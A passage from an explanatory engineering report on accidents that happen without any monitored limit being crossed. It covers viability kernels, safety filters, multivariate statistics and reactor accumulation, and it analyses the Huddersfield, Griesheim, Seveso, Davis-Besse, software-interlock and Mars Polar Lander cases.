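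The proof above also applies to records of past readings. If a safe state and a dangerous one have produced identical readings all along, no rule based on those readings can tell them apart. A driver who has been cruising at a steady speed, or has braked only gently, is in this position. If the driver brakes for a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the car slows at that rate on either surface.

Something like this probably happened at Talerddig. The driver had braked twice on the approach, each time at the lightest setting, which normally slows the train at about 0.29 m/s². Even the poor grip on the rails in the loop was enough for that. RAIB's data show signs of sliding only as the brakes approached full pressure.

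The information must also arrive in time. Suppose our driver tests the brakes on ice when the gap is 200 m. A second later the driver knows the road is icy, but the vehicle is now 171 m from the obstacle and needs 196 m to stop. An earlier test would have left enough room, provided the road ahead was no more slippery than the stretch tested. On a railway, for example, grip can vary considerably over short distances.

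Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, use past sensor readings to estimate a hidden variable, the rate at which hydrogen leaks while a ship is taking on fuel. Ordinary sensors measure the current concentration of hydrogen in the air, and an automatic shutdown acts when the gas becomes flammable, at about 4%. A slow leak and a fast one can give the same reading, but the fast one leaves far less time to respond. Their program therefore estimates the leak rate from readings in the first ten seconds after any sensor detects hydrogen, then forecasts how the gas will spread.

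Flehmig and colleagues tested the program on data from a 5.8-metre channel with 29 sensors. For leaks of 0.04 to 1.27 grams a second, its estimates of the leak rate were off by 0.052 grams a second on average, with the largest errors for some of the fast leaks. Its concentration forecasts based on these estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points. That is a large error relative to a limit of 4%, so it makes sense that they keep the automatic shutdown separate and use the forecast only to advise operators. Measurements can similarly fail to reveal the state of a chemical reactor if unreacted ingredients build up while its temperature stays normal.

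### When a limit is crossed too late

In the dry-road example with the original limits, a vehicle approaches at a steady 30 m/s. Once the gap falls below 75 m, the driver can no longer avoid a collision. The gap doesn't reach its 20 m limit until the vehicle has travelled another 55 m, which takes 1.8 seconds. The collision is therefore an accident without a threshold crossing.

For those 1.8 seconds, the vehicle has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes such states using the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever. Once a system leaves the kernel, it fails within a finite time whatever anyone does. For our vehicle on a dry road, the kernel is every state with d ≥ v²/12. A limit gives a useful warning only if the reading crosses it while the system is still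 inside the kernel, with enough time left to respond.

An invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves once it is inside. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. It is forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller keeps the system inside from every state in the set.

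The vehicle shows the difference between controlled and forward invariance. Its margin h = d − v²/12 is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, both shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant, and even a driver with no margin left can stop right at the obstacle. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is therefore controlled invariant. But it isn't forward invariant under a driver who is looking at a phone, because at a steady 30 m/s the margin shrinks by 30 m every second. In STAMP's terms, failing to brake when the margin reaches zero is an unsafe control action.

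The box of separate limits is not even controlled invariant, meaning that from some states inside it, no control action can keep the vehicle inside. For example, a vehicle exactly 20 m from the obstacle and moving towards it will leave the box whatever the driver does. This is harmless at 10 m/s, because the vehicle can brake in time, but at 30 m/s it will hit the obstacle even if the driver brakes.

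*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a way to find a viability kernel. The procedure starts with a list of every state from which the system can avoid failing on its next move. It then removes the states from which every move leads to a state that is not on the list, and repeats this step until no more states are removed.

In an imaginary board game, a car is travelling at three squares a turn and can slow down by one square a turn before each move. With one free square ahead, the car must move at least two and crashes at once, so that state is never on the list. With two free squares, it survives the first turn but is left with a speed of two and no room, so it crashes on the next. The first round of elimination therefore removes the starting state. With three free squares, the car moves two, then one, then stops, so that state stays in the kernel.

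Real systems are harder to analyze because speed and distance vary continuously, and a computer usually has to divide them into a grid. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard methods can then label unsafe states as safe, and proposes a method that errs on the side of caution at any grid size. Neither kind of calculation helps if engineers used the braking rate for a dry road and the road is icy.

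After an accident, investigators can sometimes work out when the system left the kernel. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) does this for recorded car journeys. A program uses the recorded paths of the other vehicles to search for any combination of braking and steering, within the grip of the tyres, that would have avoided the collision. A warning is useful only up to the last moment at which the program finds such a combination. The method assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted, which is reasonable only over a short period.

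### Controlling the margin

Engineers can also build the margin into the controls with a safety filter, a program that checks each command and changes it if necessary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes an early approach that effectively never lets the margin shrink. Our vehicle would then have to brake fully whenever it moved towards an obstacle, however distant. The modern approach lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero.

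Suppose the filter lets the margin shrink by at most half its current value each second. At 30 m/s with a gap of 175 m, the margin is 100 m and may shrink by 50 m a second, so the driver does not need to brake. When the gap is 115 m, the margin is 40 m and may shrink by only 20 m a second, which requires braking at 2 m/s² or more. At 75 m, the filter requires braking at the full 6 m/s². *On the Degree of Safety* states the theorem that, under suitable mathematical conditions, a controller that follows such a rule will never leave the safe region.

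The theorem applies to the vehicle described by the equations. On ice, a filter based on dry-road braking would calculate a margin of 40 m at the 115 m gap, when the true margin is minus 110 m. It would command gentle braking in a vehicle that is already certain to crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists what a filter needs besides correct calculations, including up-to-date estimates of the system's state, justified bounds on the errors in those estimates, and a corrective action that is possible.

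### Hotelling's T²

For most plants, nobody has a formula as simple as the one for stopping distance. But engineers usually have plenty of readings from normal operation, and they can check whether the current combination of readings fits the usual pattern. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) illustrates this with a factory that measures two properties of its product. When one is high, the other is normally low. A customer complains about a batch in which both properties are within their limits, but when the two values are plotted against each other, the batch falls well outside the usual pattern.

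A statistic known as Hotelling's T² measures how far a combination of readings is from normal, taking into account how the readings usually vary together. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Each has limits at 3 standard deviations above and below its average, a common choice in quality control. One now reads 2 standard deviations high and the other 2 low, so both are within their limits. For two variables, with z₁ and z₂ as the deviations and r as the correlation, the formula is

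T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

With these readings, T² is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. An alarm limit of about 11.8 would give false alarms on 0.27% of normal readings, the same rate as limits of ±3 on one thermometer. This assumes that the readings follow a bell curve and that there is enough past data to know their correlation well. If both thermometers had read 2 standard deviations high, T² would have been only 4.2. T² is much higher here because the thermometers normally agree closely, and a disagreement of 4 standard deviations is about nine times the typical disagreement.

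*Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods* (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995) tested the method on a simulated polyethylene reactor. Deposits building up inside the reactor affected five measured properties of the plastic and the process. T² detected the problem in every affected sample, while separate charts for each property would have missed two.

A large plant may have hundreds of readings, many of them nearly duplicates. The same researchers recommend summarising them as a few main patterns and calculating T² for those. A second statistic measures how badly the patterns fit the latest readings, which can reveal trouble of a kind that has not occurred before. The researchers applied these methods to data from an oil refinery and an industrial polymer plant, but complained that most of industry still relied on separate charts.

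An unusual combination isn't necessarily dangerous. The disagreement between the thermometers may only mean that one of them needs replacing. MacGregor and Kourti warn that when many readings are closely correlated, T² can raise an alarm over tiny deviations that have almost no effect on the product. False alarms also become harder to predict when each reading depends on the one before, as temperatures taken every second do. Vanhatalo et al. (2015) studied this problem using simulated data.

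Dangerous combinations are not always unusual, either. If the engineers calculated T² from the speeds and gaps of drivers who routinely follow too closely, 30 m/s with a 25 m gap would count as normal. T² measures how far a system is from its own past behavior, so it is a poor guide to safety if the system has always been dangerous and has so far avoided accidents by luck.

### Why not add more sensors?

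One objection is that every accident crosses some threshold in some variable. The vehicle's margin fell below zero, and the tyres had less grip than the driver needed. On this view, accidents in which no safety limit was crossed only show that the engineers measured too little, and the solution is to add sensors.

This is often right. The proof about identical readings applies to a particular set of instruments, and a sensor that measured road grip would distinguish the dry road from the icy one. Engineers can also turn a joint limit into an ordinary one by calculating the margin continuously and sounding an alarm when it gets low. They can do this for any safe region. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) follows the standard practice of describing the region by a single function that is zero or positive inside it and negative outside.

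But then every accident crosses a threshold almost by definition. The function is useful only if engineers know which states are dangerous, can calculate it from measurements, and get the answer in time. For example, the gap between the vehicle and the obstacle always reaches zero in a collision, but an alarm set at zero would sound too late to prevent the collision.

More sensors cannot help if nobody knows what to measure. The engineers in the earlier chlorine example would have put a gas detector in the shared drain only if they had realised that gas could form there. T² can detect a problem nobody foresaw, but only if the problem disturbs the existing readings. The levels and temperatures of the two tanks were normal, so T² would not have detected the gas.

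Sometimes the variable is known but its limit is wrong, as with the contaminated reactor mixture that decomposed at a temperature below the alarm setting. A second thermometer would only have confirmed that the temperature was below that setting. The engineers lacked a laboratory test of that mixture.

Adding sensors also makes false alarms more likely. With limits at ±3 standard deviations, 100 independent sensors would give at least one false alarm in about 24% of sets of normal readings. Widening the limits reduces false alarms, but *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, notes that it makes separate charts even worse at detecting real changes when the variables are correlated. With 100 sensors, there are also 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, too many for anyone to examine one by one.

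In the hardest cases, the same reading is safe or dangerous depending on the context. An open inlet valve is normal while a tank is filling but could kill someone cleaning inside it, and a sensor on the valve gives the same reading both times. The plant could add a sensor that detects people in the tank, but somebody must also write the rule that the valve stays shut while anyone is inside. The rule must also require that the valve be locked before the cleaner enters and stay locked until the cleaner has left. Engineers can write such a rule precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

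## Chemical and nuclear hazards that the instruments did not show

Chemists often control a reaction that gives off a lot of heat by putting one ingredient in the reactor and adding the other over several hours. If the second ingredient reacts as soon as it is added, an operator can stop the heating within minutes by closing the feed valve. If it reacts more slowly than it is added, unreacted material builds up in the mixture. Engineers call this accumulation, and a thermometer does not measure it.

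Low temperatures make accumulation worse. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from a safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, gives the rule of thumb that a reaction runs two to three times as fast for every 10 °C of warming. By this rule, a reaction that is 20 °C too cold runs at between a ninth and a quarter of its usual speed, while the feed keeps arriving at the same rate.

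### How hot the mixture could get

Suppose the cooling fails and the operator closes the feed valve at once. The accumulated material will still react, and without cooling nearly all of its heat stays in the mixture. The temperature that the mixture would then reach is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR:

MTSR = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

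The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would warm if the whole charge reacted and no heat escaped. Engineers calculate it by dividing the heat of reaction by the heat capacity of the mixture. A typical industrial reaction releases 100 kJ per kilogram, which would warm the mixture by about 50 °C, according to ESCIS's figures.

An invented reactor with a larger adiabatic temperature rise of 150 °C normally runs at 80 °C with 10% of the charge unreacted, so its MTSR is 80 + 0.1 × 150 = 95 °C. One day it runs at 60 °C and 60% of the charge accumulates, which raises the MTSR to 60 + 0.6 × 150 = 150 °C. If the high-temperature alarm is set at 100 °C, the reactor is 40 °C below it during the cold run and only 20 °C below it during a normal run. The cold run would look safer on the thermometer, but a cooling failure would leave the reactor 55 °C hotter than it would in a normal run.

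Real reactions can be just as sensitive. Partington and Waldram (2001), in *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate*, ran one dye-making reaction at three temperatures and measured how much of its heat had yet to be released when the feed ended. The last column of the table again uses the invented rise of 150 °C.

| Temperature during the feed | Heat still to come | MTSR with a 150 °C rise |
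|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 17% | 76 °C |
| 40 °C | 28% | 82 °C |
| 30 °C | 80% | 150 °C |

Cooling this reactor from 50 to 40 °C would barely change the MTSR, but cooling it further to 30 °C would raise the MTSR by 68 °C.

### Comparing the MTSR with the decomposition temperature

Whether 150 °C is dangerous depends on which other reactions the mixture can undergo at that temperature. Many mixtures decompose when they get hot enough. Decomposition can release 20 times as much heat as the intended reaction and enough gas to burst the vessel.

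Decomposition has no fixed starting temperature that engineers could compare with the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), because it also happens in cooler mixtures, only more slowly. A German technical rule therefore defines the danger by time. *Simulation of Decomposition Reactions considering the Residual Cooling Capacity of Industrial Reactors* (Zentel, Serrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers find the temperature from which an uncooled mixture would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition. The rule suggests a maximum temperature 10 °C below that.

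If the 24-hour temperature of our invented mixture is 120 °C, the MTSR must stay below 110 °C. The normal reactor's MTSR of 95 °C meets this limit, but the cold reactor's MTSR of 150 °C does not. By the ESCIS rule of thumb, the 24 hours available at 120 °C would shrink to between 50 minutes and three hours at 150 °C.

At the chemical company BASF, where Zentel and colleagues work, a program applies this idea to reactions with ethylene oxide and similar gases. It continuously calculates the amount of unreacted oxide in the reactor from the temperature and pressure, and adjusts the feed so that a cooling failure could never heat the mixture beyond the permitted maximum. The permitted amount of unreacted oxide depends on the temperature, so this is a joint limit, like the one on speed and distance.

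The BASF team also accounts for the heat that escapes through the reactor's walls after the cooling fails. This raises the permitted maximum by 10 to 20 °C, depending on the product and the reactor. Emergency cooling can raise it by about 50 °C, but that margin exists only if the emergency cooling works when needed.

### The overcooled reactor

On 9 June 1996, a reactor exploded at a dye factory in Huddersfield, England. Partington and Waldram later tested the process. Operators added nitrosyl sulphuric acid (NSA) over five hours while keeping the temperature between 30 and 40 °C. They had made more than 100 batches a year for several years without an accident.

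That morning the batch warmed to 50 °C early in the feed. The operators stopped the feed, cooled the reactor further than they intended, and resumed feeding at 25 °C. The cold NSA cooled the batch to about 21 °C. Over the next hour or so the temperature climbed to 60 °C, the last figure on the chart, and soon afterwards the vessel burst. Its lid flew about 150 metres and hit an office wall. Nobody was hurt, because few people were at work.

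Partington and Waldram estimate that about 30% of the NSA had accumulated. The batch was warmer than 30 °C for part of the feed, which may be why this figure is far below the 80% in the laboratory. In their simulation, this much NSA was not enough to cause the explosion by itself. To reproduce the rise from 21 to 60 °C, they had to add about 34 kilowatts of heat from another source throughout that hour. A steam valve that was leaking or had been left open could have supplied that heat, and they could not rule out water getting into the reactor.

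AIChE's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a safety bulletin for plant workers, includes the same caveat. Overcooling probably contributed to the explosion, because the accumulated NSA made the reactor more vulnerable to any extra heat, but nobody has shown that overcooling alone was enough to cause it.

The batch had also been both above and below its permitted temperature range, so this accident did involve crossing a limit. But the laboratory tests also found danger within the permitted range. When the researchers injected NSA into an uncooled sample at 30 °C, the lowest temperature the factory's instructions allowed, the reaction ran away in less than ten minutes. In a normal batch, after a five-hour feed at 35 °C, the mixture was only about ten hours from its fastest decomposition, less than half the time the German rule would now require. Another 5 kilowatts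 of heat would have reduced the ten hours to about three and a half.

The factory's staff had made hundreds of batches without learning this, because a batch that stays cooled does not show how it would behave without cooling.

### Accumulation at the right temperature

One remedy is a minimum temperature limit, which AIChE tells operators is as important for safety as the maximum in many reactions. A minimum of 75 °C would have shown that our hypothetical reactor was too cold at 60 °C. But unreacted material can also build up at the correct temperature.

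ESCIS describes an accident at a plant that was making a polymer from acrylic acid, using persulfate to start the reaction. A faulty pump or a blocked inlet held back the persulfate. By the time of the accident, the reactor had received 80% of the acrylic acid but only 10% of the persulfate, and a little more persulfate was enough to make all the accumulated acid react at once.

*How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* (Gustin, 2001) describes an accident at the Hoechst chemical works in Griesheim, a district of Frankfurt, in which the temperature looked normal. On the night of 21 February 1993, workers switched off a reactor's stirrer to check the liquid level and forgot to switch it on again. They then fed in caustic soda dissolved in methanol for five hours. Without stirring, this solution and the liquid already in the reactor lay in separate layers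 and reacted much less than usual.

The reactor normally ran at 80 °C and needed cooling to stay there. This time the reaction produced too little heat, so the operators heated the reactor to 80 °C. The thermometer therefore showed the usual temperature even though the reaction was not proceeding normally. After taking a sample, someone restarted the stirrer when only 45% of the main ingredient had reacted. The layers mixed, the reaction ran away, and about ten tonnes of the mixture escaped through a safety valve and fell on the works and two suburbs.

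Gustin puts the adiabatic temperature rise of the intended reaction at about 100 °C. With 55% unreacted, the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) was therefore about 80 + 0.55 × 100 = 135 °C. He thinks the mixture reached at least 160 °C because decomposition added further heat.

The reactor had an alarm for a stirrer that failed, but probably none for a stirrer that nobody had started. The best clue was that the reactor needed heating. An operator who knew how much heat the reaction should have released by then could have worked out that most of it had not been released. Operators needed the record of heating and cooling as well as the temperature to tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one.

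Automatic controls can act on a misleading reading faster than an operator would. ESCIS describes a reactor whose stirrer, after a maintenance check, sat too high to touch the liquid at the start of a batch. Two ingredients formed layers, with the colder one at the bottom, where the temperature sensor was. The sensor correctly measured a low temperature, so the control system opened the steam valve fully. The layers warmed and expanded until they reached the stirrer, which mixed them. Pressure then broke the reactor's cover.

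### Seveso

The European Union named its laws on major chemical hazards after Seveso, a town near Milan. In July 1976 the ICMESA factory next to the town released a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely toxic chemical. The factory was making trichlorophenol, an ingredient for a disinfectant, by heating tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in the solvent ethylene glycol. Dioxin forms in a side reaction, especially when the mixture gets too hot.

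Workers loaded the last batch on the afternoon of Friday 9 July. After the main reaction, they had to distil off the glycol and then cool the mixture with a large amount of water. According to *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016), the procedure let them pause either before removing any glycol or after removing all of it and adding the water. They stopped when the shift ended early on Saturday, with about 15% of the glycol removed.

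The operators shut off the steam and, 15 minutes later, the stirrer. *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release* (Marsh, 2023) reports that they did not turn on the cooling water because they thought the reactor would cool by itself. Then they went home. At 12:37, about seven hours later, the pressure burst a safety disc and the contents sprayed into the air through a vent on the roof. No human deaths have been attributed to the dioxin, but about 200 people developed skin lesions. The release led to the evacuation of 736 people and the slaughter of about 80,000 animals.

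The mixture should have been too cool for a runaway reaction, but published accounts disagree about the temperatures. Hailwood gives 158 °C as the temperature at which the workers left the reactor and, a page later, 185 °C as the last known temperature. Cardillo's *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell'incidente* traces the figures to their original sources. Several come from Givaudan, the factory's parent company. A chemist named Salomon published Givaudan's tests in 1982.

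| Temperature | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 158 °C | The mixture as the workers left it, according to Salomon |
| 180 °C | The start of a weak reaction that later Italian tests found |
| 185 °C | The first detectable heat when Givaudan warmed a sample by 0.5 °C a minute |
| 185–190 °C | The starting temperature from which, by Givaudan's estimate, the uncooled mixture could warm by 20 °C in seven or eight hours |
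| 200 °C | The first detectable heat when Givaudan warmed a sample by 2.5 °C a minute |
| 220 °C | The start of the runaway reaction, according to Hailwood |
| 230 °C | The first detectable heat on an instrument from 1970, and the start of the violent decomposition in the later Italian tests |

The best-supported figure for the reactor temperature is 158 °C. The 185 °C figure may come from confusion with Givaudan's tests, where that number appears twice with other meanings.

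The figures for the temperature at which the reaction starts differ partly because the instruments were different. In the usual quick test, a laboratory steadily warms a few milligrams and notes the temperature at which the sample first gives off measurable heat. A slow reaction releases too little heat to detect before the sample gets hotter. Faster warming or a less sensitive instrument therefore gives a higher figure and makes the mixture look safer. HSE's *Reaction / Product testing* recommends adiabatic calorimeters, which mimic conditions in a plant, for accurate data on a runaway. An engineer who set a limit from the 1970 instrument's result would have thought the mixture was 72 °C away from danger.

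Even a slow reaction can be dangerous in a large unstirred mass, because the mass loses heat very slowly. ESCIS describes a plant that left a melted chemical in an unstirred reactor at about 90 °C over a weekend. The staff knew that 1% of it would decompose each day and accepted the loss. The reactor burst on Sunday evening. If full decomposition would have warmed the melt by 1,000 °C, which ESCIS gives as typical for a very energetic substance, 1% would have warmed it by 10 °C on the first day. If the reaction doubled in speed with every 10 °C, the next 10 °C would have taken 12 hours, the next six, and so on. Including the first day, these times would add up to 48 hours, the time from Friday evening to Sunday evening.

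Self-heating alone seems too slow to explain the Seveso accident. Givaudan estimated that at 160 °C the uncooled mixture would need five to ten days to warm by 20 °C, but the reactor's rupture disc burst in about seven hours. Something must have made at least part of the mixture hotter or more reactive.

In 1981 a researcher named Theofanous proposed that only a thin layer at the top of the liquid had overheated. As Hailwood summarises the argument, the liquid filled about a third of the reactor, and the bare walls above it were at about 300 °C because the factory heated the reactor with exhaust steam from a turbine. This steam was well above the temperature at which it would condense at that pressure, about 190 °C, so someone who knew only the pressure might have underestimated how hot the walls were. While the stirrer ran, it would have mixed any heat from the walls into the whole batch.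 Once it stopped, the walls could heat the surface by radiation. Experiments indicated that a thin layer could reach 220 to 230 °C, enough to start the runaway reaction.

A weak reaction at 180 °C, which nobody knew about in 1976, makes this explanation more plausible. It would have begun to heat the surface somewhat, so the walls may not have had to heat it all the way to 220 °C.

Gustin thinks no overheated layer was necessary. Caustic soda reacts with glycol to form a compound whose decomposition speeds itself up, so a mixture can show little change for hours and then run away. He suggests that this may have begun at 160 or 170 °C, depending on how much of the compound was present. In the tests he cites, however, the runaway followed a long delay at 190 °C, about 30 °C hotter than the mixture at Seveso. In tests by Hoffmann-La Roche, Givaudan's owner, the uncooled mixture warmed by only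 about 2 °C in a day at 160 °C. An overheated layer fits the evidence better, but the question isn't settled. Gustin complains that nobody has published a precise drawing of the equipment.

At Seveso, the last known temperature of the reactor mixture was far below the temperature at which anyone expected trouble. The evidence does not support the broader claim that the plant was well instrumented and all its readings stayed normal. HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976* says that the reactor lacked adequate equipment for measuring several fundamental quantities and had no automatic control. Nobody was watching it in the hours before the release.

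### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio came close to an accident. Its reactor sits in a steel pressure vessel with a removable steel lid, called the head. Control rods move in and out through about 69 nozzles in the head. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and turns to steam, leaving acid that can corrode the steel.

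In early 2002 workers shut the plant down for refuelling, checked for cracked nozzles and found several. On 5 March, as they withdrew a machine after working on nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped over. More than six inches of solid steel should have held it in place.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches where acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches (168 mm) of structural steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. Engineers had added the lining to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, but during operation it had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. If it had torn, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water.

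The plant's licence allowed up to one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute of leakage from unidentified sources in the cooling system. Measured leakage rarely exceeded 20% of that limit. The main exception was between October 1998 and May 1999, when leakage from some relief valves also counted as unidentified because the plant had altered the pipes behind them.

A second, much stricter limit in the licence allowed no leakage through the metal of the pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles, and required an immediate shutdown if anyone found some. The plant was therefore breaking its licence. But its instruments measured total leakage and could not distinguish a cracked nozzle from a dripping valve, so nobody was monitoring the leakage that this limit covered.

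The one-gallon limit on leakage could not protect against corrosion from smaller leaks. In tests that imitated leaking nozzles, boric acid solution ate away steel at up to four inches a year, with leaks too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. At that rate the acid would get through the reactor head in about 20 months. The NRC task force thinks the damage at Davis-Besse took several years, so the average rate was probably lower.

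### The signs at Davis-Besse

There were many other signs. Cameras showed a light dusting of boric acid on much of the head in 1996 and more in 1998. In 2000, some of the people inspecting the head were astonished to find "mountains" of it. Much of the acid had turned red or brown, which the task force calls an obvious sign of rusting steel.

Acid also coated the reactor building's air coolers, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Rust and acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. From 1998 to 2002, these monitors became inoperable hundreds of times.

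The staff treated the symptoms by installing large air filters and moving the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters clogged less often. They also asked the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed in November 1999. Cleaning the coolers became so routine that the responsible engineer would start planning the next cleaning as soon as one finished.

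The staff blamed the deposits on joints above the head, which had leaked for years and left similar deposits, and dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel. The true cause was less obvious then than it is in hindsight. However, the staff found no leaking joints in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. In May 1999 they fixed the relief valves that they blamed for the extra leakage, which gave them a good test of their explanation. Leakage fell but stayed at three to five times its earlier long-term average, and the coolers kept getting dirty.

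The regulator and the industry had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and decided that inspectors would notice it in time. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a note on the lessons of the case, says that the discovery still took both by surprise. At Davis-Besse, an engineer noted in 1996 that the camera could reach only 50 to 60% of the head. The part it could not reach included the centre, where deposits remained even after cleaning. The task force concludes that the plant, the industry and the NRC could have prevented the damage.

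A limit on increases in leakage would have been more useful than the limit on the amount. Unidentified leakage rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998 but stayed below the limit of one gallon a minute, and the plant had no rule for responding to such an increase. The task force recommended that the NRC set action levels for worsening trends.

### Better sensors or better knowledge

The three questions from the start of this report give different answers for the four main cases.

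| Case | Was the dangerous quantity monitored? | Did a reading leave its limits in time? | Did any equipment fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huddersfield, 1996 | No, only the temperature and not the unreacted NSA | Yes, the temperature was too high and then too low | Unclear; a steam valve may have leaked |
| Griesheim, 1993 | No, only the temperature and not the unreacted material | Apparently not before the stirrer restarted | None that Gustin reports |
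| Seveso, 1976 | No, nobody measured the surface layer | None that we know of, but measurement was poor | None established |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Only as part of the total leakage | Leakage stayed mostly within the licence limit, but leak alarms sounded | Yes, a nozzle cracked |

Griesheim comes closest to an accident in which no threshold was crossed. Seveso may be another, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. Davis-Besse does not qualify, although it is often described as a plant whose leakage stayed within its limit. That description is mostly true of the licence limit, but this report counts any limit with a safety alarm, and the leak detection alarms sounded. In April 1999 leakage also passed 0.75 gallons a minute, the plant's own criterion for closer attention. People had these warnings in time but explained them away.

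An interlock that keeps the feed valve closed unless the stirrer is turning would very likely have prevented the Griesheim accident, and it needs only a cheap sensor to detect the stirrer's motion. The chemistry was understood, since Gustin calls missing agitation the most frequent cause of accidents in reactors of this type.

Better leak detectors would probably have revealed the cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse. In 1993 the NRC encouraged the industry to develop them, but no plant installed any. Still, the staff might have missed the significance of a new detector's readings, as they did with the radiation monitors' clogged filters, which were evidence of the leak. They needed to know that red deposits meant rusting steel, and to take that more seriously than the restart schedule.

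The operators at Huddersfield could see that the temperature was wrong, but they lacked the laboratory results that would have shown how much NSA could accumulate at 30 °C and how close even a normal batch was to decomposition. After testing the chemistry, engineers designed the rebuilt plant with a flow meter, scales under the vessels, automatic trips, and a system to dump the reactor's contents into a tank of cold liquid if the temperature left its limits.

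Seveso depended most on missing knowledge. If Theofanous was right about the hot layer, a thermometer at the surface could have revealed it, but in 1976 nobody had a reason to put one there. An alarm set to 230 °C would have been useless in the main body of the liquid, and at the surface it would probably have sounded too late. Shell lacked similar knowledge at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014, when a liquid that its engineers considered harmless reacted with a catalyst. But the workers at Seveso could have avoided the danger without understanding the chemistry if they had followed the procedure, which prohibited stopping halfway through the distillation.

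A company can also learn from an accident but apply the lesson too narrowly. In September 2012 a tank of acrylic acid exploded at a Nippon Shokubai plant in Himeji, Japan, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. The European Commission (2016) reports that acid had stood too long in the warm upper part of the tank, where it reacted with itself and heated up. The tank had too few thermometers to show this. After the same kind of accident in a similar tank in 1994, the company had fitted continuous temperature measurement, but only to tanks that received liquid above 80 °C from a distillation column.

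## Software and interlocks that worked as specified and caused accidents

An interlock on the stirrer could have prevented the Griesheim accident, but interlocks and control programs can also cause accidents while working exactly as specified. A program applies its rule whenever the stated conditions hold, including in situations its designers did not consider.

Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists three ways in which reliable software can be unsafe. The software may correctly carry out a dangerous requirement, the requirements may omit something that safety depends on, or the software may do something that isn't in the requirements. Ordinary testing against the requirements is a poor way to find any of these problems.

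### A reactor with its controls frozen

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a batch reactor, which Leveson retells in *Engineering a Safer World*. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water to the condenser that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

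One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held both flows steady, as specified. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the reaction sped up while the water flow stayed near its starting rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air. In Kletz's account, the operators had meanwhile checked the gearbox and found its oil level normal.

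Leaving the controls alone is usually cautious in a plant that is running steadily, but in a batch process the right settings change from one stage to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts once the catalyst is in, and that 10,000 kilojoules warm the batch by 1 °C. The temperature holds steady if the computer freezes the controls after the cooling has reached 500 kilowatts, but if the cooling is still at 100 kilowatts, the other 400 warm the batch by 2.4 °C a minute, or 60 °C in 25 minutes.

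The specification should have required the cooling to rise to match the reaction once the catalyst was in, regardless of any alarm. Margetts (1987), a paper on programmable controllers, made the general point that the right emergency shutdown for a batch process depends on the state the process is in. The designers could also have had the computer start the full cooling before adding any catalyst. It could then have frozen the controls between the two steps without danger.

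The danger came from the difference between the heat produced and the heat removed, which the rule for faults did not take into account. Neither Kletz nor Leveson gives the reactor's temperature readings, so their accounts don't show whether a high-temperature alarm sounded in time. Leveson presents the case as an accident in which no component failed, although the false oil signal suggests a faulty sensor. But a true signal would have had the same effect, so a better sensor would only have postponed the accident until the gearbox really did run low on oil.

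### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It was not designed to send data during descent, so there is no record of what happened. JPL managed the mission, and its Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives an early shutdown of the landing engines as the most probable cause. The board had little doubt, but it could not rule out other explanations, such as a steep landing site or a loss of control as fuel shifted in the tanks. The account below is therefore a reconstruction from the software and ground tests.

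The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the surface, or they might tip it over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The program used the sensors as follows:

1. Starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, it read each sensor 100 times a second. If a sensor showed contact twice in a row, the program set a flag for that leg to "landed".
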